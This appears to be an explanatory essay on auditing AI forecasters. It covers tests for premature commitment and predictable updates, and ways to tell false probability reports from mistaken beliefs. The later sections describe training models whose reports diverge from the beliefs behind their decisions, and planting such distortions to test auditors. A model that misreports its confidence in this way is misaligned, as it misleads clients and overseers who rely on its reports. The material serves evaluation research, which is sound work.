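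The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. Confidence barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

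So the model had largely settled its forecast before it reasoned, but after it saw the evidence. Most prompts contained five news articles, which the model had processed before it gave the forced answer. In a separate test on the smaller model, removing one article changed the stated probability by more than five points in 460 of 1,303 cases, though some of these changes were probably random. A model can therefore commit before it reasons and still use all the evidence in its prompt.

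The 67% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two batches of reasoned answers would agree. The smaller model gave its most common answer in 30% to 66% of runs, depending on how random the sampling was. Some of the differences between forced and reasoned answers are therefore likely noise.

An auditor could make a model that searches for articles give a forecast after reading each one. Suppose the forecasts are 55%, 66%, 70%, 70% and 70%. The last two articles may have contained nothing new, or the model may have ignored them. To find out, the auditor can give the same articles to a fresh copy in reverse order. A forecaster that uses all five should end near 70% again. If the copy reaches 50% after three articles and stays there, the articles it reads first are probably determining the forecast.

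### When a preference stops changing

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. They forced the model to choose a direction at 98,310 points in the reasoning behind 1,276 moves. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes.

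The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also wrote down a commitment to a move, and in all but one of these its forced choice had already settled. The forced choice settled a median of 523 tokens before the written commitment. An auditor who used the written reasoning to date decisions would therefore usually date them too late.

The model's accuracy on questions about features of the grid, such as nearby walls, barely changed when it committed, from 82.8% to 83.0%. Only 14 of its 682 changes of preference coincided with a change in whether one of its answers about the current grid was correct.

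This is weak evidence of premature commitment, because the model could see the whole grid from the start and no new evidence arrived. It had also switched its preferred move six times, on average, before settling. Even after settling, its preference could change when Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%, it switched to the suggested move 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. An assertion is a poor substitute for evidence, but the result shows that a settled preference can still respond to new information.

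Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for commitment in a model's internal state. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared the runs' internal states at the fourth step. On questions where the states were more similar, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this link disappeared once they accounted for runs that had retrieved similar text. Similarity also did not distinguish questions the model usually got right from questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. They conclude that their measure detects stability and cannot by itself show that a commitment was premature.

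### Updates that follow a pattern

A forecaster who expects to say 75% tomorrow should already say 75% today. If her reports are honest and she uses evidence correctly, nobody can predict her next change from her present report:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}-p_t \mid p_t]=0.$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. The forecaster at 70% satisfies it, because the second article is equally likely to raise or lower her forecast by 20 points.

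In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turn this property into a test. They fit a straight line to many updates,

$$p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,p_{\text{before}} + \text{error},$$

and call the slope $M$ the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, as they would if the model took whatever it considered next as support for its first opinion.

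The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of prompt. The tasks were forecasting, judging disputed opinions from a Reddit forum, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. At 0.037, a forecast of 80% moves about 1.5 percentage points further upward in one step of reasoning than a forecast of 40%, and the effect can build up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

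Combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasting, the fitted Brier score was just below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a score of 0.04. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so even the models with Martingale Scores near zero did little better than that.

Predictable updates have causes other than stubbornness. Suppose a forecaster hedges in her first reports and is honest later, so that 34% becomes 30% and 66% becomes 70%. Her Martingale Score is 0.25, although she has ignored no evidence. Random errors lower the score, because a first report that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o estimated each model's probability from its written reasoning, and its estimates had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other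 judges, human and machine. Errors in these estimates may have hidden some of the effect.

The way an auditor collects the forecasts can also create a pattern. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized, although the model had received no new information. Most of the drift disappeared when the list began with five answers that the model had given separately. An auditor who takes a series of forecasts within one conversation should therefore repeat the series without any new articles and compare the results.

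A forecaster can stop reading too early and still get a perfect Martingale Score of zero. If her earlier updates were unpredictable and she stops after honestly reporting 70%, she makes no further updates, so her score stays at zero however much evidence she leaves unread. He et al. studied only how models reason and left the search for evidence to future work.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her reports. Uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly from $p_0$ to $p_T$,

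$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\big].$$

In the example, the second article moves the forecast by 20 points in either direction, so movement is $0.2^2=0.04$. Uncertainty starts at 0.21 and becomes 0.09 at 90% or 0.25 at 50%, for an average of 0.17, so the average reduction is also 0.04. If the forecaster instead treats every second article as good news and always moves to 90%, her movement is still 0.04, but her reported uncertainty falls by 0.12, far more than that movement can justify.

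The identity follows from the martingale property. For a single update, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals

$$(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1}),$$

which averages zero if the direction of the change is unpredictable. It is negative when forecasts move away from 50% too often. This is the usual result of underreacting to news or, if the bias is strong enough, of giving too much weight to an earlier opinion. Overreacting produces too much movement instead.

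People seem more prone to the second fault. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others.

Random variation in a language model's reports can hide stubbornness in this test. If each report varies independently with a standard deviation of five points, the noise adds, on average, 0.005 to movement per update and nothing to uncertainty reduction. Over ten updates it adds 0.05, which is more than the genuine movement in the example. The auditor can average repeated answers at each step or estimate the noise and subtract it. Augenblick and Rabin also advise using the test only when total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 75 questions like the one in the example.

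The test also cannot detect predictable updates from 50%, where $2p_t-1$ is zero. For example, a forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75% has movement and uncertainty reduction both equal to 0.0625, although her updates are completely predictable.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in an experiment and in market data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. In a forecaster who did both, the errors could also cancel on average, so an auditor should sort updates by the strength of the news. This requires an outside measure of how much each piece of news should have mattered. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses changes in aggregated human forecasts. If the crowd overreacted, a sensible model would appear to update too little, so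 agreement with the crowd is only a rough guide.

The identity also holds for a forecaster who stops early and reports honestly, so, like the Martingale Score, it can't detect that she stopped early. If the auditor counts the outcome as her last update, a forecast of 70% moves by 0.3 with a probability of 70% and by 0.7 with a probability of 30%. The expected movement is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$, which equals her uncertainty when she stopped. To detect that she left the article unread, the auditor has to find out what it would have added.

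### Swapping the evidence and the reader

Ye and colleagues measured the value of a model's research separately from its skill in turning evidence into probabilities. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training with their method, then gave each set to several models that could not search for more. All of these models had the same prompt and scoring. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no part in the training, so their scores could show whether the new articles were useful to other models. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.

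| Reader | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Each row shows the effect of better research. All four readers scored better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016. Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of better reporting, which improved the score by about 0.06 with either set of articles. Changing both the articles and the reader improved the score by 0.074, from 0.702 to 0.628, and about a fifth of that gain came from better research.

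These differences measure how much the information gap and the reporting gap change, but not how large either gap is, because no reader is perfect and neither set contains everything that was available. A poor reader may also gain little from good articles, so results from independent readers matter.

A trainer could test a speed reward by applying the same method to two copies of a model, one trained with a time penalty and one without. If independent readers forecast better from the articles found by the copy without the penalty, the penalty has made the other copy miss useful evidence. If they forecast equally well from both sets, the shorter search may have left out only repeated information.

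A model can also search less without any reward for speed. Ye and colleagues compared their method with OpenForecaster, which trains a model on articles chosen in advance. The OpenForecaster model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, against 12.4 for the untrained model. On one benchmark its Brier score was worse, at 0.765 against 0.731, although it picked the right outcome slightly more often. The researchers think it was forecasting from less evidence. But on a second benchmark its Brier score was better than the untrained model's, so the number of searches alone is a poor measure of the harm.

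### The case for stopping early

Early commitment can also be efficient. Sarfati and colleagues used forced answers to decide which questions needed reasoning. They measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers before it reasoned, then divided the test questions into thirds.

| Spread before reasoning | Accuracy of forced answers | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
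| Narrow | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| Wide | 9% | 13% |

They then trained a simple classifier to let the model answer at once when the forced answer looked settled and to have it reason otherwise. This used 30 to 47% fewer tokens than full reasoning, depending on the set of questions, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. The accuracy differences were not statistically significant, but with only 302 questions in the main test set, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss.

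This result supports shortening the reasoning but not the search, because the model had the same articles whether or not it reasoned. The articles contained the correct answer only 5% of the time when the spread was wide, compared with 16% when it was narrow. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that questions with a wide spread need more evidence instead of more reasoning, but they did not test this. A trainer who rewards shorter reasoning and shorter searches equally could save tokens where the model's answer is already stable, but at the risk of losing evidence where its answer is still a guess.

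Whether an early stop hurts the client depends on how much she values her time. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 leads the forecaster to skip an article that would improve its Brier score by 0.04. If the delay is as bad for the client as a Brier score 0.05 worse, skipping the article is the right choice. If the delay is only as bad as a score 0.01 worse, the penalty is too high and she loses 0.03 per question. The forecaster commits prematurely in both cases, but the trainer should change the reward only in the second.

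### Continuing the search

An auditor can test directly whether a forecaster commits too early by finding the evidence it left unused and measuring how much that evidence would have helped. After the model stops searching on its own, the auditor continues the search, then gives the original articles to one copy of a reader and the longer set to another. If the forecasts from the longer set score better over many questions, the model stopped too soon.

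In the example, where the extra article is worth 0.04, the auditor needs about 130 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the article moved the forecast by only ten points either way, it would be worth 0.01, and the auditor would need about 630 questions for the same chance.

If the reader updates correctly, an auditor can estimate the information gap between the two sets of articles before any outcome is known, by averaging the squared difference between the reader's two forecasts. For example, if the reader moves from 70% to either 90% or 50%, the estimated gap is 0.04. Random variation and overreaction would both inflate this estimate, so the auditor should first check how far the forecasts move when the extra articles are irrelevant.

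The extra articles have to come from before the forecast date, and whoever selects them should not know the outcome. Otherwise, the auditor could always find an article that supported the correct answer and would judge almost every unsuccessful forecast premature. One article that would have helped on one question is also weak evidence that the forecaster should have kept reading, because the next unread article might have misled it. The auditor needs to measure the average benefit of further reading over many questions.

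If unread evidence would have helped, the auditor still has to find out how the model decided to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examines this with a search tool that fails at first and may later recover. When the prompt gave Qwen3-8B permission to stop, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool recovered after three failures. It could not have known that the tool would recover, so stopping was not always unreasonable. But its stops did not depend on what the searches had returned, and agents given a stated budget tended to stop at the deadline. Under a speed reward, an auditor can run the same kind of test by varying how useful the early results are. A model that weighs the delay against the value of more evidence should search longer when its results are informative and its forecast is still changing, while a model that has only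 learned to finish quickly will stop at about the same point every time.

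## Whether a false report can be told from a mistaken belief

An auditor who finds that a forecaster's reports are too extreme still has to find out why. Suppose two forecasters each answer 1,000 questions on which the evidence supports 70%, and 700 of the events happen. One believes 70% but reports 78% because her reward includes the linear bonus with $\lambda=0.4$. The other has misread the evidence and sincerely believes the 78% she reports. Both have a calibration error of eight points and a Brier score of 0.2164, so the auditor can't tell them apart by comparing their reports with the outcomes.

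Let $h$ be the step that turns the evidence $E$ into a belief, and $g$ the step that turns the belief into a report. Then

$$p = g(h(E)).$$

An auditor who sees only the evidence, the reports and the outcomes can measure the combined effect of the two steps but not the effect of each. To separate them, she needs questions where the belief is hardly in doubt, a way to change $g$ without changing $h$, or behavior that depends on the belief but not the report. For example, she could offer each forecaster a contract for 74 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens. The one who believes 78% should buy it, but the one who believes 70% should not.

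With a person, few would doubt that a belief lies behind the choice. With a language model, researchers disagree about whether there is one.

### The dispute over belief

Researchers who think that models have beliefs apart from their reports often rely on interpretationism. This is the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. On this view, an auditor doesn't need to find the belief inside the network.

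The best evidence for this position comes from Smolin and Wilder, who found that one inferred number predicts many of a capable model's answers. In a harder test, they estimated how this number relates to decisions in two subject areas, then predicted decisions in a third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but were much worse for weaker ones. Inferring two numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. If reports and decisions came from unrelated habits, a second number should have helped. But a second number would also not help with a model that always exaggerates by the same rule, because one number would still determine both its reports and its decisions.

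Reward training may also weaken the link between reports and decisions. In the hail experiment by Sun and colleagues, training on reports improved the reports far more than the decisions. If a single belief had guided both, they should have improved together.

Others regard a report as just another output and hold that only its error can be measured. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The training procedure gives the skeptic a strong argument. Suppose a trainer trains two copies of a model on questions whose true probabilities are known, giving both the same evidence. One copy receives the true outcomes and is rewarded with the Brier score plus the linear bonus. The other is rewarded with the Brier score alone, but the trainer has falsified some of the outcomes it receives. For events with a 70% chance, she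 has changed 8 of every 30 "no" outcomes to "yes", so 78% appear to happen.

We might say that the bonus teaches the first copy to make false reports and the altered data teach the second a mistaken belief. But if the trainer changes the outcomes at other probabilities to match, the expected reward changes with the report at the same rate in both cases:

$$-2(p-q)+\lambda(2q-1) = -2\left(p-\left[q+\lambda\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]\right).$$

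The left side is the rate under the bonus, and the right side is the rate under the altered outcomes. Without GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, the two copies receive the same updates on average. Any difference between the finished copies would come from noise in training, so testing them would reveal little about which one had the bonus. This holds for beliefs between about 14% and 86%, where the bonus doesn't push the best report to 0% or 100%.

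The distinction may matter even to a client who only wants better forecasts. The skeptic can argue that the client can read every 78% as 70% whether the report is false or the belief is mistaken, but that correction may fail when conditions change. If the model exaggerates only on questions marked urgent, for example, correcting every forecast would distort its honest forecasts on the rest.

A third group therefore argues that the distinction matters only if it predicts behavior elsewhere. Yamin, Tang and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. A developer would need to improve the agent's probabilities to fix the first problem, and change how it weighs the burden to fix the second.

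The two forecasters who report 78% would also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both read an article that is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen. The forecaster who believes 70% should move to 82%, because her odds double from 7:3 to 14:3. Under the linear bonus, she then reports 95%. The one who believes 78% should move to 88% and report that. An auditor could therefore tell them apart by their next reports, provided that both update correctly and the auditor knows how strong the new evidence is.

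This method fails when the distortion comes from counting early outcomes double. Under that weighting, a forecaster who believes 70% reports 82%, and after the article she reports 90%. A forecaster who sincerely believes 82% also moves to 90%, because the extra weight and the article both multiply the odds.

An auditor can measure differences in behavior, but she has to limit the possible explanations for them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out that if an agent's preferences can depend on the evidence as well as on the outcome, some set of preferences will explain any pattern of actions, even if the agent has no beliefs. They exclude such preferences by assumption. Without a similar assumption, an auditor could attribute every mismatch between reports and choices to unusual preferences.

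### Hedging and overconfidence without a suspect reward

A model may hedge or exaggerate even if nobody has trained it on a forecasting score. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that combines forecasts from several copies of a model, each of which searches the news and forecasts independently. They used OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 without training it further, and found that its forecasts were too close to 50%.

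To correct this, they multiplied the log odds of each combined forecast by $\sqrt{3}$, which turns 70% into 81%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, this improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%. Alur and colleagues think the hedging probably comes from training on human ratings of the model's answers, but did not test this.

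The median forecasts of human superforecasters also benefited from a similar correction, with a best multiplier of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the system. Such a correction can help even when nobody has hedged. If ten forecasters each read a different article and honestly report 70%, their average is 70%, even though the ten articles together may support 90%. Some of the apparent hedging may therefore come from combining forecasts, since Alur and colleagues corrected an average of ten runs and the superforecasters' median combined about eight people's forecasts.

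A model's written reasoning can also look like an admission of hedging when its report may be honest. When asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it would "shave the probability from 98% to 97%" to hedge against unlikely events. But the risks it listed were real possibilities, such as a record falling around a major competition or a mistake on Wikipedia, the source for the answer. If those risks lowered its estimate, 97% was an honest report.

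Not every general model needs this correction. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same multiplier to GPT-5.1, its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The multiplier may have been too strong, so the worse score does not prove that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. For example, if events reported at 70% happen 73% of the time, changing the report to 81% turns a three-point underestimate into an eight-point overestimate.

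A model can also be overconfident when overconfidence doesn't increase its reward. Damani and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone, and it was badly overconfident even though its stated confidence had no effect on its reward. To show that a particular term in the score causes exaggeration, an auditor therefore has to compare models or questions that differ in that term.

### Questions with known probabilities

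One solution is to state the probability in the question, so that the forecaster has little room to misread the evidence. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, the economists Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) used known probabilities to correct people's reports for their attitudes to risk, which can make them hedge even under a proper score. They first asked participants about events with known probabilities and recorded how the reports differed from those probabilities. They could then use the differences to infer beliefs from later reports. If someone reports 65% for a known chance of 70%, a report of 65% on a real question suggests that she believes 70%.

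Offerman and colleagues tested 93 people on known probabilities from 5% to 100%. Participants reported exactly 50% about 15% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from honest reports. Correcting a report of 50% can't recover a single belief, because several beliefs lead to that answer.

An auditor could use the same method on a language model with questions that resemble its training questions. For example, she could tell the model that an official will draw one winner at random from 1,000 entries for tickets to a football final, 700 of them from local residents, and ask for the probability that a resident wins. A model that follows the linear bonus with $\lambda=0.4$ would report 78%. It would report 64% if residents had submitted 600 entries, and 92% if they had submitted 800.

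Under the early bonus of 0.04 for reports of 90% or more, the model would instead report honestly up to 70%, then jump to 90%. The auditor can look for these patterns before any draw takes place, and a handful of answers at each probability may be enough if they vary little.

If the model reports 78% for the draw, the auditor can ask how many of 1,000 such draws a resident would win on average. An answer of 700 would contradict the report and suggest that the model can work out the right probability but doesn't report it. She should also put the same questions to a copy saved before reward training, in case the model already exaggerated then.

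An honest answer is weaker evidence, because the model may copy the 70% from the prompt but still exaggerate when it forms an estimate from news articles. The auditor can make copying harder by describing an 80% chance that a hearing takes place and a seven-in-eight chance of approval if it does, which together give 70%. But a wrong report could then also be an arithmetic mistake. Questions with known probabilities also can't show whether the model would have stopped its search too early, because they already contain everything it needs.

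### Varying the weight of the suspect term

A trainer can compare several copies that differ only in the weight $\lambda$ on the suspect term, rather than just one copy trained with the term and one without. For a belief of 70%, the extremizing formula predicts reports of 70%, 74% and 78% when $\lambda$ is 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The table compares this explanation of a 78% report with two others.

| Weight of the linear bonus | Belief of 70%, reports follow the bonus | Belief of 78%, bonus has no effect | Belief of 78%, reports follow the bonus |
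|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| $\lambda=0.2$ | 74% | 78% | 84% |
| $\lambda=0.4$ | 78% | 78% | 89% |

If the trainer had only the copy with $\lambda=0.4$, she couldn't tell the first two explanations apart, because both would produce a report of 78%. With three copies, she can estimate the belief both from the report at $\lambda=0$ and from how quickly the reports change as $\lambda$ increases. Each increase of 0.1 in $\lambda$ should move the report by a tenth of the belief's distance from 50%, which is two points for a belief of 70%. If the two estimates differ, the formula does not fully describe what happened in training.

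The formula also predicts no change at 50% and a fall from 30% to 22% as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.4. Testing these predictions helps rule out a general tendency to report higher probabilities. The trainer could also train a control copy with a bonus for being on the right side of 50%, which should leave the best report unchanged. If that copy exaggerates just as much, the incentive to report a higher number is probably not the cause.

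Differences between training runs could hide the effect. If repeated runs with the same reward typically vary by four points, detecting the eight-point shift takes roughly four runs at each weight, and detecting the four-point shift takes about 16. Short training runs may also produce smaller shifts than the formula predicts. The trainer should therefore rely more on a steady increase across the copies than on an exact match at one value. She should also leave out GRPO's division, which can make even the copy with $\lambda=0$ exaggerate.

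A shift that grows with $\lambda$ would show that the bonus changed the reports, but not whether the model makes false reports or has come to believe the higher probabilities. To distinguish these, the auditor can ask every copy for decisions in separate sessions, with stated gains and losses that make acting worthwhile above a 74% chance. If all the copies decline to act while their reports rise from 70% to 78%, the bonus has changed the reports without changing what guides the choices. If the copy with $\lambda=0.4$ acts, the reward has also produced a mistaken belief, which the model is reporting.

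### Planting a known distortion

Even a well-designed test may miss most distortions, and measuring how many it misses requires knowing which models are distorted. The trainer can distort some models on purpose and give auditors a mix of distorted and undistorted models without saying which is which.

To plant a false report, the trainer could reward a model's probabilities with the Brier score plus the linear bonus, and reward its decisions according to the true outcomes. If training succeeds, the model reports 78% for a group of events but makes decisions as if the chance were 70%. To plant a mistaken belief, she could reward both the reports and the decisions using altered outcomes, in which 78% of those events appear to happen. A third model, trained on true outcomes without the bonus, would be the honest control.

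All these models should make their decisions in separate sessions, so that an earlier report can't influence a decision. The trainer should then check the finished models, because training might not have produced the intended behavior. When the costs set the threshold for acting at 74%, only the model with the planted mistaken belief should act. Its reports should match those of the model with the planted false reports.

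Each test then gets two scores, the share of distorted models it detects and the share of honest models it wrongly flags. Suppose a test flags 16 of 20 distorted models and 3 of 20 honest ones. If one in ten models in actual use is distorted, only about 37% of the models it flags would be distorted, because honest models are much more common. Because the test was tried on only 20 distorted models, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

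Yuan and colleagues came close to this design when they extremized GPT-5.1's reports and found more violations of the consistency rules. But they changed the numbers after the model produced them, so their test could not show how a model trained to exaggerate would behave. A full experiment would also vary the size of the planted distortion, because a test that reliably detects $\lambda=0.4$ may miss $\lambda=0.1$, which moves a report only from 70% to 72%.

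### The missing experiment on speed

No published experiment appears to train a language model on a reward for speed and accuracy and then test whether its reported probabilities are honest. *SearchArt* and *When Evidence is Sparse* both use objectives that combine accuracy with speed, so trainers already have a reason to run such an experiment. Existing benchmarks may offer little help. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of eight papers on agent benchmarks, none of which reported the cost of running the models, and call for researchers to report cost and accuracy together.

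The predictions are clear enough to test. The table shows the best reports for two stated probabilities under four rewards. The last column is for the earlier example of the forecaster who believes 70% and could improve the expected Brier score by 0.04 by reading another article.

| Reward | Report for a stated 75% | Report for a stated 85% | Next article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 75% | 85% | Reads it |
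| Brier score minus 0.05 per article | 75% | 85% | Skips it |
| Brier score plus an early bonus of 0.01 for reports of 90% or more | 75% | 90% | Reads it |
| Brier score plus an early bonus of 0.04 for reports of 90% or more | 90% | 90% | Reads it |

The trainer would need several runs for each reward. She could compare the copies' reports on the same articles, then have independent readers compare their searches. If a copy trained with the bonus of 0.04 reports 90% when the stated probability is 75%, she should also ask it whether to take an action that is worth taking only if the chance is above 80%. If the copy declines, its report is false by its own standards, but if it acts, it may have come to treat 75% as 90%.
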